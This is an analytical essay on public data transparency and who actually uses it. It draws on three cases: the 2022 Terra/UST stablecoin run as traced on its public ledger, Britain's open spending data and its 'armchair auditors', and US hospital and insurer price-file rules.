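Terraform Labs, the company behind the network, created two linked tokens. LUNA's price moved freely. UST was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed price, in this case one dollar. Large rivals such as Tether backed their coins with assets like US Treasury bills. UST instead relied on a program that would always exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of new LUNA, or a dollar's worth of LUNA for one new UST. The program destroyed the tokens it took in.

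Suppose UST falls to $0.98 while LUNA costs $80. A trader can buy 1,000 UST for $980, swap them for 12.5 LUNA and sell those for $1,000, making $20 before fees. The trader's purchase raises the price of UST, and the swap removes 1,000 UST from circulation. If UST rises above a dollar, traders profit by swapping in the other direction, which creates more UST and lowers its price.

This works only while people are willing to buy the new LUNA. If there were 10 billion UST and 1 billion LUNA, and LUNA traded at $80, swapping every UST would create 125 million new LUNA and increase the supply by 12.5%. If LUNA traded at $10, the two tokens would have the same total value, and the same swap would create a billion new LUNA and double the supply. These figures assume a steady price, but in practice people sell the new LUNA and its price falls. The next person to swap then receives more LUNA, which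 pushes the price down further in what traders call a death spiral.

Liu and colleagues add that it need not have been dangerous for LUNA and UST to have the same total value. Investors who understood that UST was a claim on LUNA would have allowed for the extra tokens when valuing LUNA. But social media discussions suggest that many valued LUNA separately, and thought it could no longer support UST once its total value fell to that of UST. The gap between the two was about $4 billion on 7 May 2022 and closed on the evening of 9 May, just as UST dropped to $0.75.

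By then most UST was in Anchor, a savings program on Terra that paid about 19.5% a year when similar programs on Ethereum paid 2–3%. Borrowers' interest didn't cover this, so Terraform subsidised it, spending $6 million a day by April 2022. Liu and colleagues point out that anyone could in principle see the subsidies on the ledger, but they doubt that small investors understood the risk. In late April fewer people joined Anchor and more left, which suggests that some depositors were worried.

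Investors who couldn't read the ledger had to rely on someone who could. One of the most vocal was Terraform's co-founder, Do Kwon, who repeatedly played down the chance of a run. Kwon later pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 15-year prison sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Seeks Dismissal of Terraform Insider-Trading Suit* (2026).

### What it took to read the ledger

Bitcoin's ledger is mostly a list of payments. Terra's ledger also recorded the activity of thousands of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and move money automatically. Each had its own data format, and many depended on others. Liu and colleagues' data, which covers October 2020 to May 2022, contains 228 million transactions, 657 million log entries and 3.7 million addresses. More than half of the log entries were routine votes on token prices.

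A literal reading of these entries could be badly wrong. In one transaction, a smart contract called Nexus repaid a loan of 16,226,512 UST and immediately borrowed 16,227,559 UST. Adding the two transfers gives more than 32 million UST of activity, but Nexus had only increased its loan by 1,047 UST.

The economists, from MIT and the London School of Economics, knew of no source of fully processed Terra data, so they ran their own copy of the network's software. Two analytics firms, Nansen and Flipside, taught them how to interpret the records and supplied data to check their work against. Both firms also provided labels for addresses, as tracing firms do for Bitcoin. The ledger didn't cover trading inside ordinary exchanges, so the team got those records from another company, Kaiko. Few depositors could have done all this during a run, given how much help finance professors needed afterward.

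### Who left and who stayed

On 7 May, two large addresses withdrew 375 million UST from Anchor (a later passage of the paper gives 400 million). Wallet A (the paper's label) withdrew 45 million UST at about 5 a.m. and sent it to the exchange Binance. Around noon, Wallet B withdrew 175 million and moved it to Ethereum but did not sell it.

At 9:44 p.m. Terraform removed 150 million UST from a trading pool on Curve, an automated exchange on Ethereum, to put them in a new pool. Four minutes later Wallet A withdrew its last 85 million UST, then sold them on Curve in a single transaction. UST fell to 0.8% below a dollar. Wallet B then sold 150 million, other large holders sold too, and the discount reached 2.5%.

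Terraform and the Luna Foundation Guard, an organisation set up to defend UST, spent about $2.5 billion buying UST and LUNA over the following days. UST's price stayed near a dollar until the evening of 9 May. Many small investors bought UST on 8 and 9 May, apparently hoping for a bargain.

Liu and colleagues sorted addresses by how much UST each had in Anchor on 6 May, leaving out smart contracts, intermediaries, large institutions and addresses with less than 100 UST. Depositors with over 10 million UST had withdrawn almost everything by the end of 12 May. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST started withdrawing almost two days after the largest depositors did, and still had about half their money in Anchor at the end of 12 May. The smallest depositors, on average, kept adding money until 10 May.

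| UST in Anchor on 6 May | Addresses | Average loss, 6–13 May | Had ever used a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 43,885 | 76.49% | 21% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 63,360 | 60.05% | 28% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,688 | 46.29% | 36% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 10,397 | 36.74% | 47% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1,230 | 31.85% | 60% |
| Over 10 million | 109 | 26.58% | 65% |

The economists treated using a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, as a sign of sophistication. Percentage losses fell steadily as deposits grew, though rich investors still lost more in dollars. At the top group's average loss rate, someone with 10 million UST would have lost about $2.7 million.

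Two features of the calculation make the percentages less certain. The calculation covers six tokens, including LUNA, so part of the gap may reflect what people owned rather than when they left. The economists also valued coins at their price when they left an address, so someone who sent UST to an exchange at $0.95 and sold it there at $0.30 would appear to have lost only 5%. Neither problem seems likely to explain a difference of 50 percentage points, especially since the withdrawal times show the same pattern.

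### Skill, wealth, attention and access

The losses alone don't show that rich investors were better at reading the ledger. Liu and colleagues tried to separate sophistication from wealth by comparing addresses with similar balances. They counted how many exchanges each address had used, noted whether it had used a bridge, and measured how much it traded relative to its balance.

On average, losses were 4.7 percentage points smaller for each additional exchange used and 3.7 points smaller for addresses that used a bridge. The paper says that heavier traders lost less, but its figures support this only for balances between 10,000 and 1 million UST. Among smaller depositors, heavier traders lost more. Wealth mattered far more than any of these measures. Addresses with over 10 million UST lost about 47 points less than those with under 1,000, after allowing for age and sophistication. All the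 factors together explained only 12% of the variation in losses.

None of the measures records whether anybody looked at the ledger. Someone with accounts at several exchanges may understand the market better, but also has more places to sell. In *Arbitrage Effectiveness and Stablecoin Run*, Joshi (2025) found that liquidity, the ability to sell without moving the price much, disappeared first on smaller exchanges and lasted longest on Binance. Two people who saw the danger at the same time could therefore have lost very different amounts, depending on where they held accounts.

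Attention could also explain much of the effect of wealth. Halving the average loss would have saved someone with 500 UST about $190, and someone with 10 million about $1.3 million. Paying an analyst to watch the market makes sense to save $1.3 million but not to save $190. A small depositor might have been able to read the warning signs but reasonably decided not to spend the weekend watching for them.

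Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to the exchange FTX, swapped 314 million UST for LUNA, more than any other Anchor depositor. Most depositors avoided the swap because its fees rose with volume and LUNA's price could collapse before they sold. Liu and colleagues think Alameda's privileged access to FTX gave it an advantage. But at most 700 million of the 12 billion UST in Anchor went through the swap, so this advantage can't explain the general pattern.

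Some of the first sellers may also have known things that were not on the ledger. In *Complaint* (2026), Todd Snyder, the court-appointed administrator winding up Terraform, alleges that the trading firm Jane Street sold its UST using confidential information. He claims that a Jane Street employee who had interned at Terraform got the information from former colleagues. According to Invezz's *terraform bankruptcy lawsuit targets jane street over terra collapse* (2026), the central claim is that Terraform withdrew 150 million UST from a pool without announcing it, and that a wallet linked to Jane Street withdrew 85 million from the same pool within ten minutes.

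Jane Street denies insider trading. It argues that Terraform's withdrawal had been visible to the market for ten minutes before Jane Street's 85 million sale, and that it sold because UST was already weakening (DL News, *Jane Street dismisses insider trading allegations over role in $40bn Terra collapse*). In June 2026, Snyder was urging the court not to dismiss the case (Price, 2026, *Jane Street Used Tips To Dodge Losses, Terraform Says*).

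Ten minutes' notice on a public ledger was enough for a professional trading firm, if Jane Street is right, but hardly enough for someone who checked their savings once a week. If Snyder is right, the firm's timing owed more to private contacts than to skill at reading public data. One firm's conduct wouldn't explain why losses fell so steadily across 160,000 addresses, but it could change the account of how the run began. Before the lawsuit, Wilkins (2023) asked in *Discussion of "Anatomy of a Run"* what information or incentives had prompted the first large sellers. Wilkins also asked whether the excluded accounts might matter, since a smart contract could have sold automatically when UST slipped.

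The claim that transparency widened the gap is harder to test. Liu and colleagues argue that investors could see each other's withdrawals, which sped up the run and favoured those who were watching. Wallet B's owner moved coins at noon but waited to sell until other large holders were leaving, which fits this account. It also fits an investor who watched only the price, which anyone could see without a blockchain. Testing the claim would require a similar run in which withdrawals were secret. Wilkins notes that traditional finance produces similarly unequal outcomes when large and small investors mix, so the gap might have been just as wide on a closed system.

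### The hidden rescue of May 2021

UST had already lost its peg a year earlier. On 19 May 2021, China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency, LUNA fell from $16 to $4, and its total value fell close to UST's. Wealthier investors withdrew from Anchor while poorer ones kept depositing. UST fell 10% below its peg but recovered within days, which looked like proof that the mechanism worked.

UST's price recovered partly because somebody was buying. Liu and colleagues found four addresses that bought a combined 135 million UST on Curve during the episode. In a later lawsuit against Terraform, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that a third party had restored the price in return for heavily discounted tokens. That party was Jump Trading, which bought a net total of more than 62 million UST over five days. Anyone could have seen large purchases on Curve, but not who was behind them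 or what Terraform had promised in return.

So an investor could have followed the public data closely and still drawn the wrong conclusion. This may have contributed to the losses in 2022, when older addresses lost more than newer ones of the same size. Liu and colleagues suggest that the owners of older addresses may have trusted UST because they had seen it recover, though they may also have been loyal to the project. By 2022 the supply of UST was much larger, and traders could see that the reserves for defending it were smaller than the amount of UST people might want to sell.

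Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims* reports that Jump must face most of the claims in a proposed class action by investors, who say it misled them and manipulated the market. Terraform's administrator, Snyder, sued Jump separately, and Jump responded by accusing Snyder of trying to avoid Terraform's own $4.4 billion fine.

### Explaining the collapse afterwards

The same ledger was much more useful once the crash was over. On 27 May 2022, two weeks after UST collapsed, Nansen published an analysis that traced the wallets behind the first large sales. Outsiders can seldom do this after an ordinary bank run, because the bank's account records are confidential. Liu and colleagues could check Nansen's analysis and test the popular theory that a single attacker had caused the collapse. They concluded that growing doubts about the system were a likelier cause.

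People who studied the ledger after the collapse knew that UST had failed, which days to examine and which wallets had moved first, and they could take a year over the analysis without anyone losing money. A depositor looking at the same ledger on 6 May had to decide whether a worrying subsidy would lead to collapse next week, next year or not at all.

Even so, some of the early explanations were unreliable. Jump's cryptocurrency unit published its own study in 2022, which Bloomberg covered in *Jump Report Shows Big Investors Exited Terra While Retail Bought*. Using public transactions, Jump found that large depositors quickly cut their Anchor holdings by almost 15%, while those with less than $10,000 added more. Liu and colleagues later found the same pattern. But Jump also thought the wallet behind the $85 million sale was unlikely to belong to a professional trading firm, and Snyder now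 attributes the sale to one of the largest such firms in the world. The study did not discuss Jump's own part in defending UST, which would have been hard to learn from the ledger alone.

The explanations came too late for depositors to save their money, but some may still recover part of it. Individual investors have assigned their claims to the trust that Snyder represents, and any money it wins will go to Terraform's creditors. Anyone can use the ledger to date the disputed sale to the minute. But Snyder relies on emails and private messages to show what the seller knew, and redactions hide much of that evidence from the public.

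## Open government data: what evaluations found about its users

Open government data is official information that a government puts online for anyone to reuse, usually for free and in files meant for software rather than people to read. Britain began an ambitious programme in 2010, and its ministers expected ordinary citizens to search the files for waste, but few did. Citizens had less at stake than depositors on Terra, whose own savings were at risk. A taxpayer would save only 10 pence by spending a weekend finding £50,000 of waste in a city of 500,000 people.

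### Britain's armchair auditors

In May 2010, Prime Minister David Cameron told departments to publish every new spending item over £25,000 from that November. Councils were to publish everything over £500 from January 2011, and crime figures had to be detailed enough for people to see what was happening on their streets. Cameron said in *Letter to government departments on opening up data* that this would help the public hold officials to account, save money and let businesses build products from public data. He also predicted that "a whole army of effective armchair auditors" would stop ministers getting away with waste, as Frank (2015) recalls in *Unless we change the way we think about transparency*.

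Each entry was to give the date, the amount, the supplier's name and a description of the purchase, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Government Spending Data (Publication)* (2010). An entry might record that a department paid Harcourt Ltd £31,200 on 14 March for "professional services". A reader can't tell from this what the firm did, whether it did it well, or whether another firm would have charged less. Ben Worthy, a politics lecturer at Birkbeck, told MPs in the Public Administration Select Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) that council files often listed only a company, an amount and the part of the council that had paid.

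Ministers had high hopes for these files because they were also abolishing the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils. Worthy and Waugh (2024) say in *More open, more democratic or better at hiding* that the government hoped citizens would replace such institutions. In a news story, *Armchair auditors pore over council spending data*, the government soon cited 7,000 views of a web page linking to councils' files as growing evidence that the army of armchair auditors existed. The views showed that people had found the links, but not that they had opened or understood the files.

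### The National Audit Office's evaluation

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, reviewed the programme in *Implementing transparency* (April 2012). It found that the government's data portal, data.gov.uk, listed 7,865 datasets by December 2011, up from 2,500 in January 2010. The portal had received more than 1.75 million visits, but over four-fifths of visitors left from the home page or the main data page, apparently without opening any data. If that share applies to visits, fewer than 350,000 went any further in about two years. The auditors cautioned that people might have reached the same data through other websites or apps.

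When the National Audit Office released its review, it noted that government departments reported little interest in the files they all had to publish, such as those on spending over £25,000. But the police crime map had an estimated 47 million visits between February and December 2011.

Spending doesn't explain why the police crime map drew more readers than departments' standard releases. The map cost £300,000 to set up and more than £150,000 a year to run. Estimates of the extra staff costs of the standard releases ranged from £53,000 to £500,000 a year per department, so some departments spent more on files that few people read than the map cost.

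Some users of the spending data were criminals. The auditors reported £7 million of attempted fraud in local government that was directly related to transparency releases. A fraudster who knows which building firm a council pays, and roughly how much, can pose as that firm and ask the council to send the next payment to a new bank account.

### Why people used the crime map

People already wanted to know about crime in their area, and they could type a postcode into the crime map to see the crimes recorded nearby, because somebody had already sorted and mapped the records. To find out whether a council overpaid for road repairs, a person had to find the right files, combine several months of them, work out which suppliers repaired roads, and then repeat this for other councils. Central government departments were no easier to compare, because they lacked common spending categories and many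 published late.

Frank, who studied several councils' use of open data, adds that the spending files covered the wrong subject. David Heald, cited earlier on effective transparency, separates information about what a public body spends from information about the services it provides and the results it achieves. Parents, for example, care more about what their children learn than about what the council pays teachers. Frank found one dataset about services (the number of parking places) and none about results among those the government asked councils to publish.

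The crime map was popular but did not become a way to hold the police to account. Helen Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told the same committee of MPs that people might be looking at crime data to compare places to live. *Perceptions of the policing and crime mapping 'Trailblazers'*, a 2012 Home Office study by Ray, Davidson and colleagues, draws on interviews with 22 policymakers and practitioners and on 14 focus groups across seven police areas. It cites a national survey in which the share of people who had used an online crime map in the past year rose from 3% to 13% after street-level maps appeared. Focus group members mainly wanted to avoid becoming victims. They knew few ways to hold the police to account and doubted that they would have much influence.

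Some focus group participants also drew doubtful conclusions from the data. A new page on police and court outcomes grouped cases by outcome rather than by offence, so people couldn't judge whether a sentence was light for the crime, but some still took the page as confirmation that the courts were lenient. A phone app in Surrey showed the locations of neighbourhood officers. People saw fewer officers than they expected and thought the police were inactive. Focus groups can't establish how common these reactions were, but they suggest that simplifying data can mislead people if it removes the information they need to make a fair comparison.

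### Who read the council files

Worthy investigated the council spending data with freedom of information (FOI) requests, a survey of councils and interviews. In the survey, 60% of councils described use of the data as low or very low. In an article that Talk Africa reposted, Worthy wrote that the FOI replies showed an average of 200 page views for the spending pages, but did not say over what period.

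Businesses appeared to be the largest group of readers, perhaps because the files could help them find contracts, contacts and information about competitors. Campaign groups made up only 5%. Councils can't see who opens a public file, so these are estimates. Worthy and Waugh later compared the spending data with FOI requests and the older right to inspect a council's accounts.

| Rank among users | FOI requests | Spending data | Inspection of accounts |
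|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Public | Business | Journalists |
| Second | Journalists | Journalists | Campaign groups |
| Third | Campaign groups | Public | Public |

The first column suggests that public apathy is not the whole explanation. One estimate put FOI requests to local government at 467,000 in 2017, and in two polls between 10% and 15% of people said they had made a request at some point. Many requests were about allotments, parking and road conditions. People who make a request already have a question and an official has to find the answer, whereas people who open a spending file have to think of a question and find the answer themselves.

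The spending data did lead to some accountability. A few residents used it to challenge Barnet council's plan to outsource many of its services. A journalist used Openly Local, a website that made councils' spending searchable, to compare what different councils paid the care-home company Southern Cross. But Worthy, in *David Cameron's Transparency Revolution*, concludes that the scrutiny came from people already monitoring government. Councils told Worthy they feared the data would help private companies portray public services as expensive, even though the companies did not have to publish the same information about themselves.

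Later reviews were also critical. In *Statistics and Open Data* (2014), the Public Administration Committee saw "no sign" of the promised army of armchair auditors (quoted in Boswarva, *UK statistics and open data*, 2014). The MPs also rejected the number of datasets as a measure of progress, because a department can raise it by splitting the same material into smaller datasets. Later in 2014, another committee of MPs found "no evidence" that armchair auditors were holding councils to account, and blamed the way councils presented their data (UKAuthority, *Councils still obscuring data from armchair auditors*). A decade later, Worthy and Waugh still described the spending data as very little used, although officials and councillors had found it helpful for their own work.

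*Making Financial Info Accessible* (2025) cites earlier work by the group Research for Action, which found that citizen auditors need a high level of skill. Even two academics, Eckersley and Ferry, learned little about outsourcing from councils' open data and the government's contracts website. Better tools or training would not have helped them if the files lacked the relevant facts.

### Evaluations beyond Britain

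Britain's results might reflect a poorly designed programme, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. In *Investigating the attainment of open government data objectives*, Zuiderwijk, Shinde and Janssen (2018) examined whether open-data programmes achieve their aims. They surveyed people taking a free online course on open government in 2016. After removing unusable entries, they had 168 responses about 156 programmes in 61 countries. Respondents named each programme's aims and rated how far it had delivered benefits such as easier access to data, economic growth and trust in government.

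Programmes with a particular aim were no more likely to deliver the related benefit than programmes without that aim. For example, those that aimed to create openness scored no better on access to data. The researchers suggest that many governments copy each other's programmes or set aims too vague to guide anyone. But their sample may have been too small, and the ratings too rough, to detect modest differences.

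The paper's best-known result is less well supported. Its abstract ranks operational and technical benefits as the most often delivered, then economic benefits, with societal benefits such as participation and accountability last. But the paper's own scores for individual benefits average about 51% for political and societal benefits, 49% for technical ones and 42% for economic ones, which doesn't support placing societal benefits last. The scores are also opinions from people interested enough in open government to take a course on it, and 43% of them had no involvement in the programme they rated. The survey provides little evidence about whether citizens read or understood the data.

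*Evaluation of the Open Data for Development Program* (Acevedo-Ruiz and Peña-López, 2017) offers better evidence on that point. Canada's International Development Research Centre, the World Bank and the British and Canadian governments funded the programme, which supported more than 50 organisations around the world. The evaluators interviewed about 40 people, reviewed some 150 documents and judged that the programme had met or exceeded all its numerical targets. For instance, it had trained 844 public servants against a target of 200, and 1,031 people from civil society organisations against a target of 500.

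Most of these achievements concerned the supply of data. The evaluators saw less progress in its use. The number of nationally useful apps was still limited, and there was no systematic assessment of what those apps achieved. The evaluators also found that the programme had difficulty reaching end users. This finding is more credible than the reported successes, because more than half of the interviewees were partners or grant recipients and so had reasons to speak well of the programme.

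### What intermediaries do and what stops them

The evaluators advised the programme to support intermediaries, such as data journalists, activists and grassroots networks, instead of trying to reach everyone directly. In Britain, one intermediary, the company Mastodon C, built a tool that let people compare what different parts of the National Health Service paid for similar medicines. Some were paying much more than others, and Worthy told MPs that the work had led to changes.

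Intermediaries need data they can combine. The MP Steve Reed, a former council leader, recalled that when his council began publishing its data, people replied that they couldn't use the format. He said fixing this was slow and expensive. A website that compares 300 councils has to solve the problem for every council that uses a different layout, and again when one changes its software.

Developers also need a reason to serve the public. Data.gov.uk mentioned about 300 applications built with government data, but Margetts's team could find only about 20 in Apple's iTunes store. Margetts expected plenty of commercial use, but pointed out that developers want to make money and have no particular reason to reveal which government data they use. Commercial benefits are therefore hard to count, and a charity or public body may need to pay for tools for ordinary citizens.

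Commercial intermediaries can also create problems. Some councils displayed their spending through a platform called SpotlightOnSpend. *Concerns raised over commercial platform used to publish local government data* reports that journalists objected to its "privileged access" to the raw data and feared this would make local reporting harder. Readers have difficulty checking an intermediary that has better access to the data than they do, as the defence in the Bitcoin Fog case also found.

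### Experiments on informing citizens

Unlike web statistics and interviews, randomised experiments can show what would have happened without the information, because researchers choose at random which people or places receive it and compare them with the others.

The largest such effort on voting is the first Metaketa project, in which independent teams ran similar trials in several countries and agreed in advance how to combine the results. Before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters information about the performance of politicians or parties, and afterward asked how they had voted. The researchers classified the information as good or bad news depending on whether it was better or worse than the voter had expected. The teams completed six of seven planned trials, one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico and two in Uganda. In *Voter information campaigns and political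 accountability* (2019), Thad Dunning, Guy Grossman and colleagues reported that, on average, neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on support for incumbents, and both estimates were close to zero.

The Brazilian trial tested something close to the armchair auditors' task. Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo gave voters in Pernambuco state flyers saying whether official auditors had approved their mayor's accounts. People said they would be much less likely to vote for an imaginary mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but learning that their real mayor's accounts had been rejected had no detectable effect on their votes.

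A Ugandan trial with 16,083 people had more success. Mark Buntaine and colleagues (2018) simplified official information about irregularities in local budgets and sent it by text message. Recipients who learned of more irregularities than they expected reported voting for incumbent councillors 6% less often, and those who learned of fewer reported doing so 5% more often. The messages had no observable effect on votes for the more prominent council chairs. Six trials with several outcomes each will probably produce some positive results by chance, so this trial needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

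These trials tested openness under much more favourable conditions than a data portal provides. Somebody had already found the record, interpreted it and delivered the conclusion to voters just before they could act on it. Even so, the effect was usually too small to detect. But private leaflets and messages may be a weak way to spread such news. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) studied Brazilian towns that the federal government chose by lottery to audit, and found that the audits hurt corrupt mayors more at the polls where a local radio station could broadcast the results. Radio reaches a whole town at once, so listeners know that their neighbours have heard the same news.

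Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared citizens with professional auditors. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Olken told some villages in advance that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In others, organisers invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some of these villages they also handed out anonymous comment forms. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated the cost of the materials and labour. Olken compared these estimates with what the villages had claimed to spend.

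The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%. Inviting citizens to take part had little effect on average. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, probably because workers knew what they had been paid and lost money themselves when an official stole, but not the theft of materials, which was a larger part of the cost. A missing lorryload of gravel costs each villager very little, and few people can tell how much gravel is in a road by looking at it.

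Most items in Britain's spending files resemble the gravel in the Indonesian road experiment. Each costs any one taxpayer almost nothing, and spotting a problem takes expertise. The comparison has limits, because an Indonesian village building a road differs greatly from an English council, and private firms continued to audit councils after the Audit Commission closed. But the experiment does not support the idea that citizens can do the work of auditors if invited.

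### Whether low traffic matters

Government data can have a considerable effect even when few people read it, and web traffic figures would not show that effect. As Worthy points out, a journalist may open a file once and write a story that thousands of people read, and a national story can reach millions. A single enquiry can also have serious consequences. In Liverpool, an FOI request revealed that councillors had had parking fines cancelled, and two of them stepped down.

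But few such stories came from the spending files. Worthy searched regional newspapers from May 2010 to August 2012 and found 148 articles containing the phrase "spending over £500". England had more than 300 councils, so this is fewer than one article for every two councils in over two years. The search will have missed national coverage and stories that used other words. A University College London study found that the local press took a great deal of interest in some councils' data and virtually none in others', according to Local Government Lawyer's *FOI boosts local government transparency but yet to affect leadership*. Where the press took almost no interest, residents had little chance of learning second-hand what their council's files contained.

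Publication might also change how officials behave, even if nobody reads the files. Olken's audits are good evidence for part of this, since officials in those villages stole less after learning that an audit was coming. But those officials knew they would be visited by a professional with the power to report them. A British official who approved a doubtful invoice for £600 faced a small chance that somebody would notice one line among thousands. It is also hard to test whether British officials became more careful, because councils began publishing at about the same time as one another, during deep spending cuts. A council that spent less on hotels in 2012 may have feared embarrassment or been short of money.

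Scrutiny can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Reed complained that TheyWorkForYou, a popular website about Parliament, counted two brief interventions, which might take half an hour, as speaking in a debate, but gave no credit for a day spent visiting community groups. An MP who wanted a good record on the site had a reason to skip the visits.

One council leader defended the unread files by comparing them to library books that nobody borrows for years until someone needs them. That is a reasonable argument for keeping records, and Terra's ledger was most useful after the collapse. But the 2010 programme promised that large numbers of citizens would inspect spending soon enough to embarrass ministers, and the comparison is a poor defence of that promise. Traffic is a fair test of whether citizens looked, but not of any effects the data had through journalists or officials. Departments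 would have had to record what readers did with the data to measure those effects, and in 2012 the auditors found that few departments were tracking the benefits of publication.

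## US hospital prices: files published for patients and used by industry

US hospitals have had to publish their prices since 2021, and health insurers have had to publish the rates they pay since 2022. In 2019 President Donald Trump said the policy would let people "go online and compare all of the hospitals and the doctors and the prices". Few patients use the data, even though someone facing a $20,000 operation has far more reason to look at it than a British taxpayer had to read council invoices. Insurers and health systems are the main users, and they use it to negotiate with each other, according to *Hospitals are posting prices for patients. It's mostly industry using the data* (2026), a KFF Health News article republished by Jefferson Public Radio.

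### What the two rules require

The hospital rule comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the largest federal health insurance programmes. It requires about 7,100 hospitals to post a machine-readable file (one meant for software) with the price of every item and service. Each hospital must also either show patients the prices of at least 300 "shoppable" services, such as colonoscopies, that people can schedule in advance, or offer an online tool that estimates a patient's own costs.

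Three federal departments issued the insurer rule, called Transparency in Coverage, in 2020. Insurers must post one file of the rates they have negotiated with in-network doctors and hospitals, and another of the amounts they allow for out-of-network care. The rule also requires a third file, on prescription drugs, but the government has never consistently enforced that requirement. Insurers must also give their members a tool for estimating costs.

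The departments saw consumers as the ultimate beneficiaries but accepted that the average person would struggle with the files. They expected software developers and other firms to present the data in a more accessible form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technical Challenges with Private Health Insurance Price Transparency Data* (2025). CMS also hoped that insurers and employers would use hospitals' files to bargain for lower prices. Industry is therefore using the data partly as the government intended, but it is unclear how much of the benefit reaches patients.

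### One operation in Dallas

A hospital's file gives up to five prices for each service: the list price, which few people pay; the discounted price for someone paying cash; the rate negotiated with each insurer; and the lowest and highest of those rates. This breakdown comes from *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

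The negotiated rates vary widely. The Congressional Research Service compared what three insurers had agreed to pay three Dallas hospitals for a major hip or knee replacement in November 2024.

| Who pays | Rate at Hospital 1 | Rate at Hospital 2 | Rate at Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | $19,599 | $23,545 | $102,369 |
| Insurer 2 | $2,537 | $56,695 | $88,559 |
| Insurer 3 | $61,515 | $14,306 | $98,995 |

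The $2,537 figure may come from a typing error or an unusual contract, and the researchers had no way to tell which. They took the data from Payerset, a private firm that organises the insurers' files.

A patient who found this table would still not know what the operation would cost them. The prices apply to one billing code, which covers joint replacements with major complications and also total ankle replacements. An operation without major complications has a different code, and nobody can be sure beforehand which code the hospital will use.

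Contract terms also make prices hard to compare. Some hospitals agree on a price for the whole stay, others on a price per day or a percentage of the list price. A rate of $6,000 a day looks cheaper than $20,000 for the whole stay, but costs more if the patient stays four days. The surgeon's fee may be separate.

The patient's share then depends on their insurance. Suppose someone with Insurer 1 has a $2,000 deductible (the amount they pay before the plan contributes), then pays 20% of the remaining cost, up to a total of $6,000 a year. If they have had no other bills that year, the operation would cost them $5,520 at Hospital 1 and $6,000 at Hospital 3. Hospital 1's price is $82,770 lower, but the patient would save only $480 by going there. The insurer, or an employer that funds its own health plan, would save the rest.

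### The size and quality of the files

Some insurers warn that a single file can reach a terabyte, about twice the storage of an ordinary computer. The Congressional Research Service tried to open more than 20 index and rate files in 2024. One insurer's index listed files for more than 1,800 plans in a single state, and one of those plans had more than 300 files. Another insurer limited downloads so tightly that downloading all its files could take weeks. Insurers do not have to keep old versions, so a researcher who cannot reach a website for a month may permanently lose access to that month's prices.

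The public files contain as many as a trillion distinct prices, according to an estimate by Turquoise Health, a company that collects and sells price data (Tradeoffs, 2024). Many of these are ghost rates, which are prices for services that a provider would never perform, such as heart surgery by a psychiatrist. David Muhlestein, who runs the data firm Simple Healthcare, says ghost rates make up more than 90% of the insurers' data (McCrear, 2026). He also helped analyse the 2025 files of Aetna, Cigna and UnitedHealthcare, and found that inpatient prices were often sparse. A huge file can therefore lack the price of an overnight stay, which is often the source of a patient's largest bills.

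### Who uses the data

Marcus Dorstel, an executive at Turquoise Health, told KFF Health News that insurers and healthcare providers use the data mainly to negotiate contracts. Turquoise has both as clients, and it uses machine learning to group related billing codes so that they can compare prices. According to its page *CY 2026 OPPS Final Rule*, it also has a team that creates price files.

Eric Hoag, an executive at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Minnesota, said the insurer checks the data to make sure it is competitive with other health plans. Doctors and hospitals look at what similar providers receive and ask for more money.

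The GAO heard a more cautious account from 16 organisations that use or study the hospital files. Many said that poor data had so far prevented large-scale, systematic use. Some, however, knew of insurers that had found they were paying much more than others and had used this to bargain. The GAO held these interviews before hospitals had to adopt a standard format in July 2024, which may partly explain why Dorstel's later account is more confident. Dorstel also has an interest in presenting the data as essential.

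Many of the organisations said users relied on vendors to clean up the files. One vendor uses the average length of a hospital stay to compare daily rates with whole-stay prices. This is sensible, but the resulting price depends partly on the vendor's assumption. The Congressional Research Service warns that private cleaning methods could make public data less transparent and create new barriers for independent users. People who read Bitcoin's ledger face a similar problem with Chainalysis's private labels.

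Employers could use hospital prices on patients' behalf, because they pay for much of their workers' care and about 180 million Americans have insurance through an employer. In one lawsuit, trustees linked to a bricklayers' union compared hospitals' published prices with insurance claims and alleged that the insurer Elevance, which administered their plan, had failed to pass on negotiated discounts. Muhlestein, who sells data services, believes employers could save more than 30% by choosing the cheapest network in their area and directing workers to cheaper providers. No evidence yet shows that employers in general have saved that much.

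Patients sometimes benefit through an advocate. One patient organisation told the GAO that it uses published prices to help people challenge large hospital bills.

### Whether patients look at prices

Many patients don't know the prices exist. *Usability of Health Care Price Transparency Data in the United States* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) reports that 49 of 76 survey respondents had not heard of the law. The sample was small and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. But older price tools also had few users. About 1% of New Hampshire's population used the state's price website over three years, and in other studies 3% to 12% of people with access to a price tool tried it.

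Maleki and colleagues also tested whether people could find a price when asked to. They gave participants three medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either Florida hospitals' own files or a simple handmade table covering 39 hospitals, four procedures and four insurers. They wanted two groups of equal size, but 54 people completed the task with the table and only 13 with the hospitals' files, because most of the second group gave up. The researchers write that people with the table found more correct answers, but the average scores in their paper show the opposite. The number who gave up is better evidence than the scores that the files were hard to use.

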